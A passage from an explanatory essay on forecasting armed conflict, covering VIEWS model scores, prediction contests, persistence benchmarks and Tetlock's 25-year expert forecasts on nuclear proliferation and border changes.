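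On the same three years, the revision raised the precision-recall score for state-based violence from 0.838 to 0.864 and cut the Brier score from 0.097 to 0.075. These gains probably overstate the improvement somewhat because of mild second-order overfitting. The researchers had used 2016–2018 to diagnose the old system's faults, and they dropped models that reduced accuracy in that same period.

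The new system forecast that Nigeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Somalia would remain the most conflict-prone countries in Africa from 2020 to 2022, with at least 25 battle deaths in eight or nine months of every year. All three already had long-running conflicts. Ethiopia was not among the three, although it accounted for nearly half of Africa's battle deaths in 2021.

Later evidence on the death forecasts is less systematic. According to a statement on ReliefWeb (2025), VIEWS correctly identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of the ten in 2024. Large wars usually last more than a year, so a copy of the previous year's list would also have got many of them right. According to the same statement, the projected death toll for Sudan in 2026 had more than doubled within a month, which means the full-year forecast depends heavily on the latest fighting.

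The dependence on recent violence also shows in where the forecasts place future deaths. *The geometry of conflict* finds that the VIEWS forecast for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023 looks like a blurred copy of the previous year's map of deaths. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 grid cells, but only seven cells passed that level. A rival model that searches for similar sequences of violence in the past predicted eight such cells. One border region in one half-year is too little evidence to establish which method is better, but it shows that a forecast can identify the right area and still greatly overstate how far the violence will spread.

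### Countries with no recent conflict

The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call the prediction of violence in countries with no recent conflict the "hard problem". Past violence is by far the best predictor of future violence, but it is of little help here. The first version of VIEWS, for example, measured conflict history partly with the term

2^(−m/12)

where m is the number of months since the last violence. The term halves with every year of peace. It is 0.5 after one year and 0.03 after five, and from then on it barely distinguishes a country that is about to collapse from one that will stay peaceful for another generation.

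Outbreaks of political violence are extremely rare. Suppose that 150 countries have had no recent conflict and that violence breaks out in two of them each year. The risk for any one country in any one month is about 0.1%. Even a warning sign that meant an outbreak was ten times as likely would raise the monthly risk to only 1.1%, so about 89 of every 90 warnings would be false alarms.

Mueller and Rauh look for such signs in newspapers. News coverage changes from month to month even in a peaceful country, whereas income and political institutions hardly change. Tracking every possible signal in millions of articles would produce far too many variables for so few outbreaks, so they first reduce the text to a small number of topics, which are groups of words that tend to appear together. Their team's entry in the 2023/24 VIEWS contest was a random forest that used 15 such topics and each country's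 conflict history as inputs.

The contest is a poor test of how much news improves forecasts. Its scores depend mostly on the size of wars already under way, so a model could give excellent warning of a few small outbreaks and barely improve its score. A fair test would score forecasts only for countries with long periods of peace, and it would take years to collect enough outbreaks.

VIEWS has tried to predict new conflicts by adding models trained only on the first month of conflict after two years without it. In the country ensemble, such a model was poor at predicting conflict in general but the best at recognising the first month of a new conflict. Even so, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will erupt there.

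The Early Warning Project ranks countries by their risk of a new mass killing over two years, which largely avoids the question of timing. In tests on past data, its top 30 countries included about two in three of those that had a new mass killing. But the list includes countries where mass killings are already under way, so it only partly addresses the hard problem.

### A contest to predict escalation

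In 2020 the VIEWS team invited other researchers to predict changes in the number of deaths from state-based conflict in Africa. The teams forecast each month from October 2020 to March 2021, before any of it had happened, and also made predictions for an earlier period as a test. They had to predict the change in

log(deaths + 1)

On this scale, a rise from zero to nine deaths counts as 2.3, but a rise from 90 to 99 counts as only 0.09. The contest therefore gave great weight to outbreaks in quiet places, which are the hardest changes to predict.

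The benchmark was a "no-change" model, which always predicted that the number of deaths would stay the same. It beat most entries on common measures of accuracy (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*). A few models did better, and the most successful individual ones tended to use complex methods and large amounts of data.

The losing models may still have learned something about escalation. In most places and months nothing changes, so the no-change forecast is exactly right and almost any other forecast is slightly wrong. Models also lose accuracy when they predict a real escalation slightly too early. If a model predicts that violence will rise in January and it rises in February, the model is wrong in both months, but the no-change forecast is wrong only in February. A government preparing for refugees might still prefer the model's warning.

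No-change forecasts can be beaten. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) describes HydraNet, a neural network that learns from patterns of violence in space and time and needs far fewer inputs than VIEWS. The paper reports that HydraNet outperformed a no-change benchmark on every task and measure, though the tests used past data.

### The 2023/24 challenge

A single predicted number does not show the risk of a disaster, which is what matters most to many users. Hegre and colleagues give the example of two forecasts. One has a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120, and the other has a 40% chance of no deaths and a 60% chance of one. The averages, 1.2 and 0.6 deaths, are both close to one, but only the first forecast includes a possible disaster. For their second contest, the organisers therefore asked for a full probability distribution, given as up to 1,000 possible death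 counts for each place and month.

Thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025, using data that ended in April 2024. They also submitted forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023 as if those years were in the future. Teams could forecast countries worldwide, grid cells in Africa and the Middle East, or both.

The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is lower when a forecast puts more of its probability close to the actual number of deaths. Suppose a forecast gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 100. It scores 100 × 0.1² = 1 if nobody dies and 100 × 0.9² = 81 if 100 people die. A forecast that is certain of no deaths scores 0 in the first case and 100 in the second.

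The example also shows why the margins in the contest were so small. If 100 people die in one such case out of ten, the first forecast is perfectly calibrated and scores 9 on average, while the uninformative forecast of zero scores 10. If the deaths occur in one case out of 100, perfect calibration improves the score by only 1%. In the training data for the grid cells, fewer than 0.4% of the monthly figures were above zero.

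The organisers compared the entries with several simple forecasts. The table shows how these did for countries, averaged over 2018 to 2023. This version of the log score groups death counts into ranges so that a forecast never receives an infinite penalty. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Simple forecast for each country | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths | 56.8 | 1.59 |
| Same as the last observed month, with some added uncertainty | 158.2 | 1.14 |
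| Any of the country's last 12 monthly totals, equally likely | 49.4 | 0.65 |
| Random draws from all countries over the past 20 years | 56.2 | 1.14 |

The third forecast, which the organisers call "Conflictology", is a persistence forecast for a whole distribution. It did far better than repeating the last month, mainly because of 2023, when its CRPS was 50, compared with 679 for repeating the last month. The data for that year's forecasts ended in October 2022, when the war in Tigray was still at its height, and the fighting stopped soon afterwards. The definition of persistence can matter more than the choice between persistence and a statistical model.

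Conflictology also performs poorly when violence far exceeds recent levels. In 2019, a relatively quiet year, its CRPS was 60% lower than that of a forecast of no deaths anywhere. In 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and the war in Ethiopia escalated, its CRPS was slightly higher than that of the no-deaths forecast.

In February 2025, partway through the forecast period, PRIO reported that Conflictology, a forecast anyone could make with a spreadsheet, was ahead of all 13 teams in both the country and the grid rankings. The closest model in the country rankings was a Markov model, which estimates the chances of moving between different states of conflict, much like the 2050 projection. The other teams' models included neural networks of the type behind modern language models.

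The grid models did better in the final results. Mittermaier and colleagues report that their model ranked first among all grid-level contributions for the full forecast period. Ranking first among contributions does not by itself show that the model overtook Conflictology. PRIO's 2026 report confirms that the challenge ended in 2025 and refers readers to a public leaderboard, but it does not name a winner at the country level.

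The winning grid model works in two stages. The first estimates the probability that anyone will be killed in a cell that month, and the second estimates how many people will be killed if anyone is. If the first stage estimates 4%, 40 of the 1,000 possible outcomes are draws from the second stage and the other 960 are zeros.

Mittermaier and colleagues also give scores for 2018 to 2023. Their main model beat the best simple forecast on CRPS in all six years, by margins ranging from about 10% in 2018 to less than 0.5% in 2021 and 2022. Its average CRPS over the six years was 0.436, against 0.449 for predicting no deaths anywhere and 0.448 for a version of Conflictology that includes neighbouring cells. The improvement over predicting no deaths was larger on the log score, where the model scored 0.077 against 0.109, a reduction of 29%.

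The CRPS margins are small partly because of how the measure works. Over the six years, the model's yearly CRPS was almost perfectly correlated with the number of people killed, so the score mostly reflects how violent the year was. Mittermaier and colleagues tested the measures on simulated data and concluded that small differences in score probably reflect sizeable differences in forecast quality. In countries and years with some violence, their models clearly beat the simple forecasts. That comparison is informative, but forecasters can't know in advance which countries and years will have no violence.

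One year is also too short to rank the models reliably. Mittermaier and colleagues found that accuracy varied so much from year to year that a model's results over one or two years were a poor guide to the next. In country-level forecasts, the ranking depends heavily on a few wars. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counts 77 countries with at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025, but Ukraine had 57,166 deaths, more than three times as many as Israel and Palestine, which came second. A model that forecast Ukraine slightly better could therefore outrank one that did better in nearly every other country.

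A third contest, run by Canada's defence department with data from VIEWS, has ten teams and was due to end in 2026. The teams are also asked to explain their forecasts.

### From months to years

Accuracy in the VIEWS tests generally fell as the horizon grew, and it fell most for the models of past violence. A model's advantage over a persistence forecast doesn't necessarily shrink, because the persistence forecast also gets worse with time and can do so faster than the model.

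The two-state example used earlier for the 2050 projection shows how this happens. Each year 3% of the countries at peace enter conflict and 17% of those in conflict return to peace, so 15% are in conflict at any time. The table gives the Brier scores of three forecasts. The first assigns every country the base rate. The second assigns a 100% probability to each country staying as it is now. The third uses the yearly rates to calculate the correct probability from each country's present state.

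| Years ahead | Base rate | Persistence | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.051 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 0.128 | 0.124 | 0.094 |
| 5 | 0.128 | 0.171 | 0.114 |
| 10 | 0.128 | 0.228 | 0.126 |

One year ahead, even the correct probabilities improve on persistence by only 10%. The improvement is 24% at three years, the outer limit of VIEWS, and 45% at ten. It grows because persistence gets worse, not because the forecasts get better. Compared with the base rate, the gain from knowing each country's present state falls from 64% at one year to 26% at three and about 1% at ten. A long-range model that beats persistence may therefore have very little predictive skill, and the base rate is the harder benchmark to beat at that range.

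This information fades more slowly in real countries, because some conflicts last for decades and countries differ in their risk even when all are at peace. These lasting differences explain why development indicators became the most important input to VIEWS at 36 months, and why the 2050 projection could still rank countries fairly well after nine years. They are much less useful for predicting when the next war will start or how many people it will kill, and the monthly systems struggle with both even a few months ahead.

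## Expert judgement over 5, 10 and 25 years

Experts can take account of things that no one has turned into data for a statistical model, such as a ruler's ambitions or rumours of a secret weapons programme. Philip Tetlock has spent four decades testing how much this helps. Nearly all of his results concern forecasts of five years or less, but one small study checked experts' probabilities after 25 years.

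### The study behind the dart-throwing chimpanzee

Tetlock began in 1984, during a bitter American debate about where the Soviet Union was heading. As he recalls in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, neither liberals nor conservatives expected reforms as radical as Mikhail Gorbachev's, but both soon explained them confidently. He decided to collect predictions before events happened.

Tetlock published the results in 2005 in his book *Expert Political Judgment*. About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists had made some 28,000 predictions, mostly about the next one, three or five years. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts rated how likely each outcome was, and Tetlock compared their answers with a forecast that gave each outcome a 33% chance.

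Many people cite the book as proof that experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. *Book Review* (2016), a blogger's review of Tetlock's later work, calls this "generally true". Tetlock notes in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that the British politician Michael Gove used the book against experts who opposed Brexit.

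Dan Gardner and Tetlock report in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that the average expert did slightly better than chance. Experts beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates but did slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Specialists did no better in their own fields than experts from other fields.

The imaginary chimpanzee was a cautious forecaster that gave each of the three outcomes a 33% chance. Its score, the sum of the squared errors for all three, is 0.67. A forecaster who threw a dart and put 100% on whichever outcome it hit would average 1.33, which is twice as bad.

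Overconfidence explains much of the experts' poor showing. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, such forecasts have an average Brier score of

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25

A forecaster who always answers 50% gets the same score. If the experts had said 70% instead, they would have scored 0.21. They knew something about the future, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

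Accuracy depended more on how experts thought than on their credentials. Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea everywhere, from "foxes", who combined many ideas and doubted all of them. The hedgehogs did worse than chance. Collins reports that when events surprised the experts, foxes revised their beliefs by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

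The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had deliberately avoided questions that experts would find "dumb". The study therefore left out much of what experts agree on and tested them where they disagree. The objection is fair, and it shows how much a result can depend on the choice of questions, which favoured the forecasters in the 25-year study.

### The intelligence tournaments and AI forecasters

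From 2011 to 2015, the US government's Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity ran tournaments to find better ways of forecasting. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that five university teams submitted daily probabilities on political and economic questions. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports that 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts of 199 events in the first two years.

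The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers, trained some in probability and put some into teams. Each year it moved the most accurate 2%, the "superforecasters", into elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they remained highly accurate over hundreds of questions. If their early success had been mostly luck, their scores should have fallen back towards the average.

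The project also combined individual forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to forecasters with good records. When people who usually disagreed converged on a figure, the project's algorithm moved it closer to 0% or 100%. If five advisers each reach 70% from different evidence, their combined evidence justifies more than 70%, and Tetlock says the project would have raised that to about 85%. He admits that this adjustment sometimes went badly wrong.

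These results are much stronger evidence of skill than the 2005 study, but AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the questions looked only months to a year ahead. *How feasible is long-range forecasting* suggests that accuracy might have declined "fairly slowly" over longer horizons, but says that nobody can know. The tournament's Brier scores are not directly comparable with the others given here. They add the squared errors for both answers to a yes-or-no question, so they run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as scores that count only one answer.

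AI systems now rival the best human forecasters on short-range questions, though none has a 25-year record yet. A few years ago, Tetlock said that algorithms had "a very hard time getting traction" in geopolitics. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports a separate comparison on questions from May to August 2026, in which ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

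### The questions of 1988 and 1997

While working on the 2005 book, Tetlock also asked a few of his forecasters some much longer-range questions. Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues say few people expected to find any skill at 25 years, so these questions were a sideline.

In both years, the forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would officially declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible border changes. Some were secessions from countries such as Canada, Sudan or Iraq, and others were changes between two states, such as Russia and Ukraine. Several of the border changes came about through war, but neither topic is war itself.

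Forecasters counted as proliferation experts if the subject was central to their careers. Four met that standard in 1988 and 11 in 1997. Nine of the 1997 group counted as experts on borders. The "non-experts" on each topic were highly educated generalists, so they were a demanding comparison group. The proliferation questions covered three horizons for each of the 21 candidates, and most people finished them in about an hour, or roughly a minute per forecast.

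The researchers wanted topics that change slowly but do change. Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 proliferation questions resolved as yes (12%), as did 9 of the 40 border questions (23%). The five proliferation cases involved three countries. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea count twice because both rounds asked about them.

### How accurate the forecasts were

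The table gives the Brier scores. The base-rate forecast gives every case the frequency that actually occurred over each period.

| Horizon | Proliferation: experts | Proliferation: non-experts | Proliferation: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: non-experts | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
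| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| All | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.07 | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

Experts clearly did better than generalists on proliferation. They did slightly worse on borders, but that difference could be due to chance. The proliferation result was surprising because experts had shown no such advantage in the 2005 study.

The proliferation experts' advantage in Brier score came almost entirely from resolution, or how well the forecasts separated events from non-events. Calibration was very good for both groups on both topics, with errors of 0.002 or 0.003. Dividing resolution by uncertainty gives the share of the possible separation that the forecasters achieved. This share is 0% for someone who gives every case the same probability and 100% for someone with perfect foresight.

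| | Resolution | Uncertainty | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, experts | 0.046 | 0.078 | 59% |
| Proliferation, non-experts | 0.023 | 0.076 | 30% |
| Borders, experts | 0.033 | 0.128 | 26% |
| Borders, non-experts | 0.038 | 0.128 | 30% |

Generalists achieved about 30% separation on both proliferation and borders, so by this measure borders were not much harder for them. Their Brier score was worse on borders mainly because border changes were more common, which raises the score's uncertainty term. The proliferation experts achieved twice as much separation as anyone else.

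These shares cover all three horizons together, and the results at 25 years alone are weaker. On proliferation, experts improved on the base rate by about 50% and non-experts by about 20%. On borders, both groups improved on it by only about 12%, compared with roughly a third at five and ten years.

Tetlock and colleagues calculate that forecasters' error grew by 0.005 a year on borders, 2.5 times as fast as the 0.002 a year on proliferation. Some growth was inevitable because more events happen in a longer period. But the error of the base-rate forecast rose by 0.08 between 5 and 25 years on both topics, so this effect cannot explain the difference. After the first decade, forecasters' knowledge lost much of its value on borders but not on proliferation.

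The AUC shows the same contrast. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to commentators, reports that the proliferation experts' AUC fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

Simple counts of right and wrong answers are less informative. Excluding forecasts of exactly 50%, proliferation experts were on the right side of 50% in 96% of cases and border experts in 90%. Always predicting no change would have been right in about 92% of cases on proliferation and 85% on borders. When proliferation experts gave a probability above 50%, however, they were wrong in only 15 of 66 cases (23%), while generalists were wrong in 45%. Of every 14 warnings from the Political Instability Task Force's model, 13 were false alarms, but it forecast much rarer events,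 and each warning had only one year to come true.

### Why expertise helped on nuclear weapons

The average 25-year forecasts for individual countries, with both rounds combined, show what the experts knew:

| Country | Experts | Non-experts | Declared nuclear power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
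| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Germany | 6% | 5% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |
| South Korea | 5% | 10% | No |
| Egypt | 4% | 8% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |
| Twelve others | 4% | 8% | No |

The generalists identified the same five leading candidates but gave them similar probabilities, between 46% and 54%. The experts gave the three future nuclear powers, India, Pakistan and North Korea, much higher probabilities than Iran and Iraq. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that about half of the experts' advantage at 25 years came from those three countries. Much of the rest came from giving lower probabilities to countries that never tested a weapon.

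In 1963, President Kennedy thought there might eventually be 25 or more nuclear powers, but by 2023 there were nine. The political scientist Etel Solingen suggested that generalists reasoned like "neorealists", who expect threatened states to arm themselves when they cannot rely on protectors, while specialists also considered the pressures against building a bomb, such as sanctions and domestic politics. The data fit her suggestion moderately well. Generalists gave higher probabilities than specialists did to six of the eight countries that a neorealist would worry about, though mostly by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

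In reasoning that survives from 1997, one expert observed that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred most of them. The expert thought sanctions were too weak to stop India, Pakistan or North Korea, and considered the Middle East the great unknown. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that a few questions could reproduce much of this judgement: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is in danger, whether alliances could reassure it, and whether sanctions, military strikes or economic help could make it stop.

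Border changes have no comparable list of requirements. A secession in Sudan and a war between Armenia and Azerbaijan have little in common, and few people know both places well. Another commentator, Daniel Treisman, argued that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. Poast adds in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that nuclear programmes are technical and that laypeople overestimate how easy it is to build a bomb. This would explain why the generalists gave higher figures for Saudi Arabia and Japan, but not why they gave lower figures for the countries that succeeded.

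All of these explanations came after the results. With only two topics, anything that distinguishes nuclear weapons from borders could account for the difference.

### The gain from averaging

Averages of many forecasts did better than the typical individual and better than the base rate, on both topics and at every horizon. The gain was largest at 25 years.

Part of this follows from the mathematics. If several people forecast the same event, their average Brier score equals

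(average forecast − outcome)² + variance of the forecasts

The average forecast's score includes only the first term. For Pakistan, the experts' average over 25 years was 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.27. The typical expert's score was therefore about 0.084 + 0.073 = 0.157, while the average forecast scored 0.084, so averaging removed nearly half the error. For Iran, where the experts' average was badly wrong, it would have removed only about a fifth.

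The averages beat most of the individuals in the group, which is more informative than how they compare with the typical member, because a simple average can never score worse than its typical member. Tetlock and colleagues also tried a more complex method, which assumes that forecasters have different information and combines it. It did best at 5 and 10 years, but simple averaging was slightly better at 25. They suggest that forecasters disagree over shorter periods partly because some know things that others don't, while over 25 years they disagree mostly because of random error.

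### Adjusting for longer periods

The forecasters raised their probabilities as the period grew, by an average of 4 percentage points from 5 to 10 years and 8 more from 10 to 25. If the risk is constant, these increases are usually too small. A constant risk that gives a 10% probability over five years gives 19% over ten and 41% over 25. Most people who gave a five-year probability of 10% or more raised it by less than constant risk implies, though proliferation experts came closest.

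Tetlock and colleagues think that the forecasters stayed too close to their first answer. A more charitable explanation is that the forecasters allowed for uncertainty about the true risk, which lowers the cumulative figure. If a country's five-year risk is equally likely to be 20% or zero, the correct answer for 25 years is 34%, not the 41% that a known five-year risk of 10% would give. Someone who sees five years pass without the event, and learns nothing else, should also lower their estimate, and a forecast made at the start has to allow for this.

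Larger adjustments would not necessarily have improved the scores. Average forecasts of proliferation over 25 years were already 6 percentage points too high, so raising them further would probably have made them less accurate on balance. Raising the forecasts on borders, where the average was 3 points too low, might have helped. A forecaster who starts too high loses less by adjusting too little, because the two errors can offset each other.

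### Forecasts of nuclear war

In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The table adds the constant yearly risk that would produce each average estimate.

| Period | Experts | Non-experts | Experts, per year | Non-experts, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
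| 50 years | 29% | 30% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The experts here were proliferation specialists, and their average forecasts are close to a constant risk of about half a percent a year. Non-experts gave much higher figures for the first decade, but the two groups hardly differ after 50 years. Forecasters who considered nuclear deterrence fragile gave higher probabilities over every period.

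Nobody used a nuclear weapon before 2022, so the experts scored better. Their combined Brier score for the 10-year and 25-year forecasts was 0.01, against 0.06 for the non-experts. A single nuclear attack would have reversed the ranking. If it had happened before 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the non-experts 0.73. If it had happened between 2007 and 2022, the scores would have been 0.40 and 0.37.

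The outcome is weak evidence about which group judged the risk better. A quarter-century without nuclear use had a probability of 89% on the experts' figures and 82% on the non-experts', so it was only 1.09 times as likely if the experts were right as if the non-experts were. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, far higher than either group thought, there would have been a 28% chance of no nuclear use over those 25 years.

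The experts' better score is also no reason to expect a safer future. They thought nuclear use was less likely in the first 25 years than the non-experts did, but their figures imply a higher chance of it in the next 25. Given no nuclear use before 2022, the chance of it between 2022 and 2047 is about 20% on the experts' figures and about 15% on the non-experts'. (This treats each group's averages as if they came from one person.)

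Tetlock and colleagues conclude that any sudden catastrophe will discredit top forecasters if they were more dismissive of it than other people were. They recommend the logarithmic score for such risks, which gives forecasters a stronger reason to take small risks seriously but cannot make a single period without a catastrophe more informative.

### How much the evidence can bear

The proliferation result is fragile because it rests on 15 experts and three countries that tested weapons. The reply reports that, at five years, acting on expert forecasts of 30% or more would have caught 82% of proliferation events, with only 4% false positives. But the only event at that horizon was Pakistan's test, so the 82% must be nine of the 11 experts asked about Pakistan in 1997. Pakistan's test also followed India's within weeks, so the two were not independent. The published significance tests make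 the experts' advantage look more certain than it is, because they treat 126 combinations of country, round and horizon as separate observations, although many concern the same country and the same event.

The researchers checked how the experts' advantage over generalists would have changed if history had gone differently. The experts' biggest error was on Iran, which by a rough calculation accounted for nearly a third of their total error at 25 years. If Iran had become a nuclear power, their advantage would have grown slightly. It would have shrunk but survived if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed. According to the reply, it would have disappeared if nuclear weapons had then spread to more countries.

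The scores also depend on what counts as a border change. Counting the dispute between China and India as one raises the forecasters' 25-year Brier score on borders from 0.15 to 0.17. The base-rate forecast's score would rise from 0.17 to about 0.19, so the forecasters would keep their small lead.

The answer scale caused a different problem. It offered only multiples of 10%, and the researchers told people to round down to zero if an event seemed closer to impossible than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. This hardly affects Brier scores but makes small probabilities almost meaningless. For instance, the experts' 5% for nuclear war within ten years has a standard deviation of 5 points, as it would if half of them had answered zero and half 10%.

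The researchers also chose questions that gave forecasters a fair chance. A topic qualified only if change was not very rare and had a frequency of at most 25% over 25 years. Border change came close to the 25% limit. If they applied this rule to actual outcomes, they excluded topics that turned out to be more turbulent. The base-rate benchmark, however, was unfairly hard to beat because it used the true frequency of change.

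Sceptics about long-range forecasting can therefore treat the proliferation result as luck in one calm period, on a topic that suited the forecasters. Experts had no advantage on borders, the subject of about half the questions. On proliferation, they still beat generalists when the researchers looked only at the hard cases, under several definitions of "hard". This weakens the further objection that an attentive newspaper reader could have dismissed Sweden or Brazil as future nuclear powers.

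The more optimistic camp, whom Tetlock and colleagues call "Moderate Meliorists", need only show that people can forecast some topics 25 years ahead, and proliferation is one candidate. They can attribute the failure on borders to a lack of reliable causal knowledge. They can also blame the rushed conditions, but that explanation is weak because the proliferation experts did well under the same conditions.

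Tetlock and colleagues propose that sceptics and optimists both commit to predictions in advance, so that neither side can explain away every result. Sceptics might predict that expertise will have no effect beyond five years, give or take 0.1 on a standard scale of effect size. Optimists might predict an effect of 0.20, give or take 0.15. The proliferation result was 0.40, which is above both ranges but closer to the optimists'. The border result was about −0.08, which is within the sceptics' range and below the optimists'. Together, the two results favour neither a general ability to forecast 25 years ahead nor a general inability.

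Extending the curves beyond 25 years adds little evidence. Tetlock and colleagues fitted a formula to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years. They projected that after slightly more than 50 years, border forecasts would be no better than always saying 50%, while proliferation experts would still do better than that after a century. But always saying 50% is a very weak forecast for rare events, since someone who knows the base rate can never score worse than 0.25. The projection also assumes that accuracy will keep declining along a curve fitted to three points.

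Poast's more basic objection is that good theories make conditional predictions. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to major instability if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, and Poast considers the forecast "actually quite accurate". It would be safer to call it untested, because the condition was never met. Conditional forecasts are more useful to governments, which need to know, for example, how sanctions would change the chance of Iran building a nuclear weapon. But these forecasts are harder to score, because only one of the alternatives happens.

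In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues discuss a follow-up tournament for 2024 to 2049. It would test whether a checklist can turn generalists into "instant experts" on topics such as proliferation. They expect the checklist to help less with borders.

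## What limits accuracy: persistence, extreme wars and changing causes

Experts and statistical models can both often identify the places at risk, but they struggle to predict timing, new outbreaks and the scale of violence. In *Predicting armed conflict*, published in *Science*, Cederman and Weidmann (2017) asked whether it was time to adjust expectations of such forecasts. Hegre, Metternich and colleagues (2017) welcomed the debate in *Being Policy Relevant in Peace Research means Forecasting* and argued that peace research must forecast to be relevant to policy. Gleditsch (2022), in *One without the Other?*, explains that anyone who recommends a policy is predicting what it will do. How far expectations should fall depends on what causes the errors, because better models can correct only some of them.

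### Persistence

Political instability in one year has a correlation of 0.86 with instability in the next. A model that uses only whether a country was unstable in each of the past two years reaches an AUC of 0.94. But onsets of instability are roughly uncorrelated with past onsets, partly because a country already in crisis cannot enter one.

The high AUC follows almost directly from the high correlation. If countries move between calm and crisis at constant rates, then

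correlation from one year to the next = 1 − onset rate − ending rate

AUC of last year's list = (1 + correlation) / 2

A year-to-year correlation of 0.86 gives last year's list of conflicts an AUC of 0.93, so the second year of history adds only 0.01. Hegre's group counted moves between peace and conflict for 1970–2009, and those counts imply a correlation of 0.80 and an AUC of 0.90. A model with an AUC of 0.9 for next year's incidence may therefore contain no information beyond last year's list.

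The same AUC is more impressive at a longer horizon, because an old list of conflicts predicts less well as it ages. With a yearly correlation of 0.80, the correlation over eight years is only 0.80⁸ = 0.17, and the list's AUC falls to 0.58. A real list would do better, since some countries are always more dangerous than others. Even so, the 2050 projection's AUC of 0.937, seven to nine years ahead, probably required more than copying old conflicts.

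Scores for onset are much lower. Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, used the Task Force's list of crises, with 109 onsets in 5,421 country-years between 1976 and 2017. Their model's inputs are regime type, infant mortality and years since the last crisis. One year ahead, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.108. Random guessing would score about 0.02, so the model has some skill. But VIEWS scored 0.864 on the same measure when it predicted the incidence of state-based violence in African countries. Much of that difference arises because incidence is more common and more persistent than onset.

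Conflict persists partly because it creates the conditions for more conflict. *Evaluating the scope and intensity of the conflict trap* (Hegre, Nygård and Ræder, 2017) describes how fighting makes a conflict more likely to continue, return after it ends, escalate and spread. In the paper's simulations of a large, poor country with no earlier conflicts, two or three years of conflict in 2015–18 led to nine more years of conflict between 2019 and 2040 than if peace had held until 2018. An unforeseen outbreak can therefore make a country's forecast wrong for two decades.

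Wars between states also depend heavily on past wars. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) found that the best model of international conflict used only past conflicts and the network they formed, and that adding other variables usually made its predictions worse. Even so, the best accuracy was about 7%. The paper suggests two possible reasons. Chance may play such a large part that nobody can do much better, or researchers may still be missing a major cause of war, in which case better models would help.

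A few models in the first VIEWS contest beat the no-change forecast, so models can predict some changes in violence. But PRIO still expects accuracy to be limited, because conflicts are "inherently uncertain".

### Wars of extreme size

Lewis Fry Richardson found that wars broke out at random at a constant average rate, and that their sizes followed a power law, a distribution in which a few extreme cases account for much of the total. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested both claims on the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle.

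Both held up well. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, with no detectable pattern in the timing. Among the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the probability of a war of size x was proportional to

x^(−1.53)

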